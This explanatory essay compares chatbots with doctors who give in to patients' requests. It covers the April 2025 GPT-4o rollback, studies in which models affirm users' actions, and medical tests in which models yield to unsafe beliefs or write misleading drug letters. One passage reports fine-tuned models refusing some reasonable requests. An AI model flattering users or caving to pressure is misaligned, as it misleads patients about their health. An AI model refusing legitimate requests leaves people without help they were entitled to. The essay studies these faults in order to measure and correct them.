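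The nearest comparison with people comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events with known outcomes, and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Spiro cites earlier work that puts the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. If errors in medical advice behaved similarly, a second person would give the patient roughly the protection in the 0.25 row of the table, and a second model roughly that in the 0.75 row. That is a large assumption. The human figure also comes from different questions, and part of the 0.77 would appear even among faultless models, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

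*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that the deviations of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, while those of the models that did worse had an average correlation of 0.90. A user who chooses her second model well may therefore get something close to an independent opinion, but she would need test results to know which models to pair.

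*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which all eight candidate answers agreed. On three sets of questions, 13% to 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous verdicts. Showing it evidence against the verdict overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong ones and only 3% to 6% of the right ones. The patient would probably learn more by giving the chatbot a pharmacist's leaflet about colds than by asking it to argue against its own answer.

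All these tests measure errors of knowledge. Flattery could make a second model's agreement even weaker evidence, because the user tells both models the same opinion.

### Tests that no doctor could sit

A researcher who wants to know whether a patient's opinion sways a particular doctor can't give the doctor the same case twice, because he will remember it. She could send case files to many doctors, but she would learn only about doctors on average. A chatbot doesn't remember earlier conversations unless its developer has given it a memory, so she can ask it about the same cold 2,000 times and mention in half of the conversations that the patient believes antibiotics will help.

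Suppose the model endorses the antibiotic in 200 of the 1,000 neutral conversations and in 260 of the 1,000 that included a stated opinion. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than about four percentage points less than 5% of the time, so the six-point gap is probably real, and only the stated opinion can have caused it. No patient would notice a difference this small from her own conversations.

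Repeating a test also shows whether changed answers are more likely to be correct. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), each model answered a multiple-choice question again after a rebuttal, 60 times for one question and 200 for another. On the second question, models that had mostly been wrong rose to about one correct answer in five, the rate expected from guessing among five options. The rebuttal had made them abandon a wrong answer without leading them to the right one. Models that had mostly been right did no better after the rebuttal, and some did worse.

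After finding a fault, a developer can examine the model's internal activity, although probes can miss what they are designed to detect. She can also compare the model with an earlier copy, retrain it, or put the earlier copy back into service, whereas a medical board can't restore a doctor to an earlier state. But in the best-documented case, there was no test to catch the flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

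On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they produced a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

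On 29 April, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, on the company's community forum). In a second explanation, on 2 May, it said that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift towards flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It still considered the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happens in general.

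Three kinds of check failed to stop the release:

- Automatic tests of the model's abilities and behaviour looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, whose work had not yet become part of that process.
- In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. The company judged this from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used it.
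- Some of the staff who tried the model by hand thought that it felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them specifically to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

The user trial was especially poorly suited to finding flattery. It relied on much the same judges as the new training signal, so a model that had learned to please them was bound to do well. The staff testers were closer to Goldman's third parties, who can appraise an expert without being his customers. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

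OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It spent two days watching how people used the model, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) links the rollback to users' complaints.

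The flattering model was therefore fully in service for about three days, far less than the career of a doctor who overprescribes. But ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's first explanation (copy kept by Longterm Wiki). Both the fault and the repair spread faster than anything comparable in medicine.

The repair also depended on people noticing the flattery. A smaller shift, such as the one from 20% to 26% in the invented test, would have caused few complaints and would have registered as an improvement in the same user trial. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behaviour problems even when trial users like the model. These promises address the right weakness because they let someone other than the pleased user reject a model.

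### How much models flatter, and who measured it

A developer can study people's real conversations with its model, but it is then evaluating its own product, as Anthropic was when it estimated that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations about personal guidance. Outside researchers can be more impartial, but they usually have to write their own questions or borrow them from elsewhere.

The largest independent comparison is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). It measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral explicitly endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. The models responded to 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful or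 dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The paper's summary says that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which almost certainly means 49 percentage points. On the advice questions, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48 higher. That would be about 58% if the 48 were a percentage increase, or 87% if it were percentage points. The Reddit disputes show that percentage points is the right reading, because the human rate there was 0% and the models' rate was 51%, and no percentage increase can start from zero. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful acts, and the average of 48, 51 and 47 rounds to 49. However, the paper reports only the models' rate for the harmful acts, so the average implicitly assumes that people would have endorsed none of them.

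The study also doesn't compare models with experts who court approval. Its human advice came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an earlier version of the paper. Reddit replies rise when bystanders approve of them, whether or not the person who asked does. The figure for disputes is 0% because the researchers kept only those in which the community had blamed the writer. The study therefore shows that models side with users far more than detached strangers do, but not whether they do so more than a doctor who wants good reviews.

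The rates also leave out many replies. Cheng and colleagues counted only those that clearly endorsed the action or clearly declined to, which for the typical model was 885 of the 3,027 replies about advice. The gap remained when they counted the other replies in various ways. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, and GPT-5 was one of the newer models, so the figures don't describe the models of late 2026. The version of GPT-4o they tested dated from November 2024, before the notorious update, and it too sided with Reddit writers whom the community had blamed. Withdrawing the update therefore removed only some of the flattery.

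*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("People Are the Ones Who Choose Agreeable AI"), a Korean blog post by Lee (2026), describes a more recent independent test of ways to reduce the problem, by de la Rosa and Madisetti at Georgia Tech. They ran 1,280 simulated conversations, with no real patients, in which a user with delusional beliefs talked to one of eight models. Instructing the model not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut the number of affirming answers by 73.8%, and having it check its own answer first raised the reduction to 77%.

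The devil's-advocate instruction changed nothing, and this result probably differs because of the information the models had. An instruction can stop a model from endorsing a belief it can recognise as false, but it can't supply information the model lacks.

### Whether the market punishes flattery

If people disliked being flattered, companies would lose customers by selling flattering models. Cheng and colleagues tested whether people dislike it in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either took their side or blamed them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

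People whose side the reply took rated themselves 1.0 to 2.0 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the reply's quality 9% to 15% higher. In the first experiment and the live chats, they said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. Many called the flattering chatbot fair or objective. In the second experiment, some participants believed a person had written the reply and others believed an AI had. Participants trusted the AI less than the person, but its flattery affected their judgment just as much.

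In the live chats, however, the researchers compared a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as justified with one instructed to treat them as morally unacceptable. Nobody knew who had been at fault in these conflicts, so the critical chatbot may have been wrong as often as the flattering one. A neutral version might have been rated closer to the flattering one than the critical one was, or even above it. The researchers left neutral replies out because readers tended to take them as approval.

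Hall and Hart (2026) tested something closer to a product that people use. According to Lee, who says he writes his blog with the help of AI, they asked 438 participants to choose a relationship problem and discuss it with one of three chatbots. The first validated the participant's view, the second challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default settings. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed replies. The default model had much the same effects as the validating one.

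The experiment covered one conversation about one kind of problem, and longer replies don't necessarily mean better decisions. People might also come to value a challenging chatbot over months, as patients sometimes do with a blunt doctor. But after the first conversation, people were less eager to return to the chatbot that made them think harder.

The complaints about GPT-4o point the other way, since they helped to get a flattering model withdrawn. The two findings are compatible, because people seem to object to flattery they recognise but reward agreement they mistake for a fair assessment. Competition for such customers would discourage gushing praise but encourage flattery that is harder to recognise. It should correct flattery better where customers soon find out whether the advice was good, as when code crashes, than where they can't tell, as when a cold clears up by itself.

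### Whether users can check for themselves

A doubtful user could still look things up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested how well this works with 106 British freelancers. Each answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated which of two answers was right, read an old GPT-4 model's answer, revised their estimate, then researched online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew the model was usually but not always right.

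After many hours of research, participants were on average more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Their accuracy was 74%, no better than if they had simply believed the model, which was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer, and this half scored 73%. Where the model's answer was wrong, specialists thought that only 39% of these questions would have pointed a non-expert towards the truth.

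The participants' accounts suggest why. When they found nothing that contradicted the model, they took this as support for it, although they often didn't know enough to recognise a contradiction. A patient might search for her symptoms, read that bacteria cause some chest infections and that antibiotics kill bacteria, and feel surer of the chatbot's advice without reading that colds are viral.

Recchia and colleagues also reexamined the sandwiching experiment of Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a model's help did better than either people or the model alone. On the exam questions, longer conversations with the model were associated with worse answers. Participants may have answered what they already knew and accepted the model's answers for the rest, which would raise their scores even if they couldn't catch its errors. But they may also have talked longer about harder questions,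 so the association doesn't prove that explanation.

The study of the freelancers didn't involve flattery, since the model didn't know what they believed. It also had no human adviser for comparison, so people might be just as bad at checking a doctor's advice. But a flattering answer agrees with what the user already thinks, so she has even less reason to look for evidence against it.

### Who can use each correction

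The corrections that work best are mostly out of the user's reach:

| Correction | Developer | Outside tester | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a question with and without an opinion | Yes, before release | Yes, once the model is available | A few times, if she thinks of it |
| Examine internal activity | Yes | If the developer shares the weights | No |
| Change the instructions | For everyone | For experiments | For her own conversations, in many products |
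| Retrain the model | Yes | Only a copy whose weights are public | No |
| Withdraw it | Yes, unless others hold copies | No, but can publish the results | Can stop using it |
| Get an independent opinion | From specialists | From specialists | From a doctor or pharmacist |

Another model can do some of the testing, but it needs checking too. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models' answers overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

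A user can most easily correct for flattery by leaving out what she hopes to hear. She can open a new conversation and ask what treats a cold, without mentioning that antibiotics have always worked for her. The model then has no stated belief to agree with, but it may still be mistaken about colds, and to catch that she needs a source that doesn't make the same mistake.

The analogy with human experts understates the risk when nobody tests a model for flattery, because one fault reaches every user and starting a new conversation tends to produce the same flattery. It overstates the risk when the developer tests each version with and without users' opinions in the prompt, lets outsiders repeat the tests, and acts on the results even if users like the model as it is. In that case, the developer can correct the model for all its users much faster than a profession can correct all its members.

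## The checks applied: a doctor and a health chatbot judged by patients

This section applies the five checks to one doctor and one chatbot with the same patient. The doctor works in primary care and worries about his reviews. The chatbot answers health questions, and its developer trains it mainly on ratings from people like the doctor's patients. The patient asks each of them for a treatment she may not need, and the risk is that she gets a pleasing but wrong answer. Commercial chatbots learn from a mixture of signals, so the evidence about this one has to be indirect.

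### What a request does to a doctor

The best evidence about doctors comes from a randomised trial with actors. Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, sent actors posing as patients on 298 unannounced visits to 152 primary care doctors in Sacramento, San Francisco and Rochester, New York. Some actors described the symptoms of major depression, for which antidepressants are a standard treatment. Others described an adjustment disorder, which is distress that follows a stressful event and usually fades with time, so the case for a drug is much weaker. The actor then asked for a particular brand of antidepressant, asked for medication in general, or made no request. Doctors prescribed an antidepressant at these rates:

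| Condition | No request | General request | Request for a brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 31% | 76% | 53% |
| Adjustment disorder | 10% | 39% | 55% |

Requests were assigned to actors at random, so the requests caused these differences. Doctors suspected that they were seeing an actor in only 13% of cases. For adjustment disorder, asking for a drug by brand name multiplied the odds of a prescription by 11. That is a pressure of 2.4 on the logarithmic scale used to compare people with models, well above the 0.8 estimated for the forensic experts, although the tasks were very different.

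Some of this pressure may be unrelated to approval. A doctor also learns from a request that the patient is willing to take the drug, and may infer that she feels worse than she looks. So 2.4 is better read as an upper estimate of how much the wish to please influenced these doctors.

For depression, doing what the patient wanted often meant treating her properly, so not every granted request should count as a failure. Kravitz and colleagues counted care as minimally acceptable if the doctor prescribed an antidepressant, referred the patient to a mental health specialist or arranged to see her again within two weeks. Among the actors portraying major depression, 98% of those who made a general request received such care, compared with 56% of those who asked for nothing.

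Doctors turned down 36% of the requests from actors portraying depression and 53% of those from actors portraying adjustment disorder, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for physicians. All the actors were insured, middle-aged white women, so doctors might respond differently to other patients.

### What goes with satisfaction

The actors had no illness, so the trial couldn't show whether giving in harmed anyone. The evidence on that is observational. Researchers compared satisfied and dissatisfied patients, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

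Antibiotics are a common example. Studies in the United States and Europe have reported that doctors prescribe them to more than 80% of patients with acute sinusitis, mostly against current recommendations. Some doctors prescribe them because they believe patients expect it. But the prescribing rate doesn't measure how often doctors are trying to please patients, since they may also be unsure whether bacteria are involved.

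*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier studies in which doctors often granted requests for care of little benefit, and patients who got what they asked for were more satisfied. Doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were also more likely to order unnecessary services, such as advanced scans for back pain. Other studies found that patients could leave satisfied without getting what they asked for if the doctor dealt with their worries, but this takes longer, so busy doctors granted the request instead.

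Fenton and colleagues then looked for harm in a national survey of 51,946 American adults. They sorted people into four groups by how satisfied they were with their doctors and examined their care in the following year, adjusting for age, income, health and earlier use of care. Compared with the least satisfied group, the most satisfied spent 8.8% more on care overall and 9.1% more on prescription drugs, counting what insurers paid. They were more likely to be admitted to hospital but made somewhat fewer emergency visits. Among the 36,428 people whose survival the researchers could track, the most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of dying than the least satisfied over an average of 3.9 years.

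One explanation is that doctors win satisfaction with treatments that do more harm than good. Another is that seriously ill people depend on and appreciate their doctors more. Fenton and colleagues tested the second explanation by leaving out people in poor health with three or more chronic diseases, and the difference in mortality grew to 44%.

Critics questioned this finding. *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* analysed the same survey and found a link between satisfaction and deaths that medical care could not have prevented, but no significant link with deaths that it could have. This would be surprising if bad care were killing satisfied patients, although deaths from unnecessary treatment might not be counted as preventable. More than half of respondents also moved to a different satisfaction group within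 a year, so one year's answers are a poor guide to the care someone received over several years.

Fenton's group studied the question again in 92,952 people. In *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019) found no link between satisfaction and mortality when they adjusted only for characteristics such as age, sex and income. When they also adjusted for how healthy people said they were, they found a link, but only among women. This may be because cheerful people rate both their doctors and their own health generously. Among women who call their health good, the most satisfied might then be sicker than their answers suggest.

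Satisfaction doesn't always go with higher spending either. The review *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* cites a study in which Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, spent $2,698 less per patient on major surgery at hospitals that patients rated highly. The observational studies therefore don't establish that pleasing patients shortens their lives. The trial with actors is a much better basis for the comparison with chatbots, but it covers only what doctors did during and after one visit.

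### What chatbots do when a patient insists

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models from 2023 and 2024 to write persuasive letters warning people about new side effects of a brand-name drug and telling them to take the generic version instead. These requests rested on a mistake, because the brand-name and generic versions are the same drug. Tylenol, for instance, is acetaminophen. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly.

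Three OpenAI models complied for all 50 drugs, a small Llama model for 47 and a larger one for 29. When the instructions told the model it could refuse, GPT-4o's refusals rose from none to 31. When they also told it to first recall which names belonged to the same drug, GPT-4o and GPT-4 each refused 47 requests and explained the mistake. The small Llama model also refused more often, but mostly without giving the reason.

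Further training worked even better. Chen and colleagues trained two of the smaller models on 300 examples of good refusals, then tested them on cancer drugs that the examples had not mentioned. GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12% to 100%, and it gave the right reason in 79% of cases. The improvement carried over to unrelated subjects such as writers' pen names, and scores on general tests barely changed. But one trained model complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests and the other with only 12, so they had partly learned to refuse more readily.

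A person who asks for such a letter may have no opinion about the drug, so this tests obedience as much as flattery. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the trial with actors in *SycoEval-EM*. In October 2025, they had 19 models play an emergency doctor, with the relevant medical guidelines in their instructions. Another model played a patient who kept asking, over ten exchanges, for a brain scan for an ordinary migraine, antibiotics for viral sinusitis or opioids for a strained back.

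On average, the models gave in to 44% of the patients who wanted a scan, 38% of those who wanted antibiotics and 27% of those who wanted opioids. Two models never gave in, five others did so in fewer than 10% of conversations, and six gave in more than half the time. Neither size, recency nor scores on medical exams reliably predicted which models would hold out. It also made little difference whether the patient pleaded fear, cited a study or simply persisted.

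The more recent *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the kind of advice people seek at home. Each of its 600 scripted conversations has five turns and starts with an unsafe belief. A physician checked what the safe answer should be. The models agreed with the unsafe belief in only 5.9% of their first replies. On the next turn, the user appealed to personal experience and accused the model of ignoring it, and agreement rose to 58.5%. By the fifth turn, when the user demanded agreement, it reached 75.7%. The patient with the cold made a milder appeal to personal experience when she told the chatbot that antibiotics had always worked for her.

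GPT-5.4-Mini did best, agreeing in 21.9% of its replies over the five turns, compared with 66.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced the average across all of them from 58% to 44%. Many of the models were small or old, and the most capable models of 2026 were not included. Another model graded the replies and counted any reply that supported the belief as unsafe, even if it included warnings. Two people who graded a sample largely agreed with that model's grades, but the sample contained only one model's replies.

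### The five checks, one by one

Other physicians examined the doctor before any patient could review him, but the chatbot's judges are patients. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), an experiment with lay raters, participants couldn't tell AI answers from doctors' answers. They rated even inaccurate AI answers as about as valid, trustworthy and satisfactory as the doctors'. Accurate AI answers scored higher than the doctors' on most measures, so the ratings may have carried some information about accuracy, but training a model on them would do little to favor true answers over plausible ones.

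Physicians help decide how developers and researchers test models. Joy and Farhan describe HealthBench, which grades models on 5,000 health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote, and MedHELM, which covers 121 medical tasks in a scheme that clinicians checked. However, a test score changes the chatbot only if its developer acts on it. Joy and Farhan add that such tests mostly assume a cooperative user. The patient in this comparison, though, wants a particular answer.

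The second check is whether approval changed beliefs or only statements. In the trial with actors, requests for medication affected the doctors' notes as well as their prescriptions. NIMH, the US National Institute of Mental Health, reports that doctors recorded a mental health diagnosis for 50% of the actors portraying adjustment disorder who asked for medication, but only 18% of those who didn't. For depression, the figures were 88% and 65%. The trial can't show whether the requests changed what the doctors believed, led them to ask more questions about the actors' mood, or made them look for a diagnosis that would justify the prescription.

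The models in these tests mostly seem to have kept their knowledge. The models Joy and Farhan tested usually gave the safe answer before the pressure began, and the models Chen tested could match the names of the drugs they wrote misleading letters about. If the chatbot is like them, this check gives no reason to consider it worse than the doctor. But none of these models learned only from patients' ratings, and training only on such ratings might erode knowledge that other training preserves.

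There is a fairly good figure for the strength of selection on the doctor, a pressure of up to 2.4 from one request. The chatbot has no equivalent, because none of these studies compared a medical model before and after training on patients' ratings. The nearest figure is 2.8, for the shopping assistant trained on customer satisfaction. Because patients can't recognise wrong answers, their ratings would probably often favour agreement, but nobody has measured the reward gap for this kind of advice.

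Having a licence, a conscience and colleagues evidently didn't stop many doctors from prescribing for adjustment disorder. Two of Peng and colleagues' models never gave in, even though they had no stake in what happened to the patient, which weakens the paper's suggestion that models may give in more easily because they lack that stake. Whether a chatbot gives in depends on whether its developer trained it not to, and training it mainly on patients' ratings would make it more likely to give in.

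A second opinion could correct either a doctor or a chatbot. If an actor portraying adjustment disorder named a brand to two doctors who decided independently, both would prescribe in about 30% of cases, and at least one would refuse in the other 70%. If a model always grants the patient's request, a second copy of it would too. A different model might well refuse, given how much Peng's models varied, but a patient who got the answer she wanted has little reason to try one. The developer could find the fault by running a test like Peng's before release.

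| Check | Doctor | Chatbot trained mainly on patients' ratings | Direction of the correction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged during training | Physicians first, patients later | Patients who often can't recognise a wrong answer | Analogy understates the risk | Moderate: lay ratings studied directly, their effect on training only inferred |
| Beliefs or statements | Requests changed recorded diagnoses, for unclear reasons | Similar models usually know the safe answer | No clear correction | Weak: no medical model compared before and after such training |
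| Strength of selection | Pressure of up to 2.4 from a request | Unknown; 2.8 for a shopping assistant | Analogy probably understates the risk | Randomised for the doctor, indirect for the chatbot |
| Pull towards the truth | Licence, conscience and colleagues, but frequent prescribing all the same | Little, unless the developer adds it | Analogy understates the risk | Weak: nobody has measured the motives themselves |
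| Correction by others | A second doctor may refuse | Copies repeat the fault; the developer can test and repair all of them | Understates if nobody tests, overstates if the developer tests and acts | Moderate on differences between models, weak on what developers do |

### If physicians rated the training answers

If physicians rather than patients rate the answers the chatbot learns from, the first row reverses, because they can tell that an antibiotic won't cure a cold. On this point, the analogy then overstates the risk.

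The third row also reverses if the physicians reward corrections. With β = 4 in the selection formula, a chatbot that starts out agreeing 20% of the time would end up agreeing 65% of the time if patients rated agreement 0.5 higher than correction, but 3% of the time if physicians rated correction 0.5 higher than agreement.

The second row changes less. A chatbot that has learned to predict its raters' beliefs will now predict physicians' beliefs, so it will be right about colds and wrong mainly where physicians are wrong. But a wrong answer could still come from either a false belief or a false statement. The fourth row changes little, because honesty pleases these raters and the training doesn't show whether the chatbot would stay honest when honesty would lose approval. In the fifth row, one fault still reaches every user. If the developer then chooses between versions by counting patients'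 clicks, lay approval again influences which chatbot is released.

The physicians also need to rate replies from later in the conversation. In Joy and Farhan's test, 84% of first replies kept to the safe advice, so physicians who rated only those would find little to correct, and the chatbot would learn little about what to do on the fifth turn. Medical training alone doesn't seem to be enough. MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma model adapted for medicine, agreed with unsafe beliefs in 48% of its replies, compared with 61% for the ordinary version of the same size. The 300 examples in Chen's study had a much larger effect on the fault they targeted. However, larger models wrote those examples, so the result is encouraging evidence for training on well-chosen answers but doesn't test physicians as raters.

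### Why the percentages cannot be compared

The doctors' 55% and the chatbots' 75.7% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that chatbots flatter patients more. The first is the share of visits in which a doctor prescribed a drug to an actor who named a brand, and that drug might be reasonable for some real patients with the same complaint. The second is the share of fifth replies that supported an unsafe belief after four rounds of pressure. Chen's 100% counts letters that no knowledgeable person should write, and Peng's 38% counts whole conversations in which a model agreed at some point to prescribe antibiotics.

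The studies also differ in their comparison groups. Kravitz and colleagues included patients who asked for nothing, so they could work out how much a request added. Peng and colleagues had no such group. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a test of nine models on diagnosis, includes both patients who state no belief and patients who assert one at five different strengths. The test can therefore separate the effect of the belief from that of the symptoms, but it has no doctors to compare with the models.

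To compare them fairly, a researcher would give doctors and chatbots the same case files, with and without the patient's request, and have physicians judge whether each treatment suited the patient without knowing which answers came from chatbots. The cases should include major depression, as the actors portrayed, as well as colds, because a chatbot that refuses every request would seem independent if tested only on colds but would leave depressed patients untreated.
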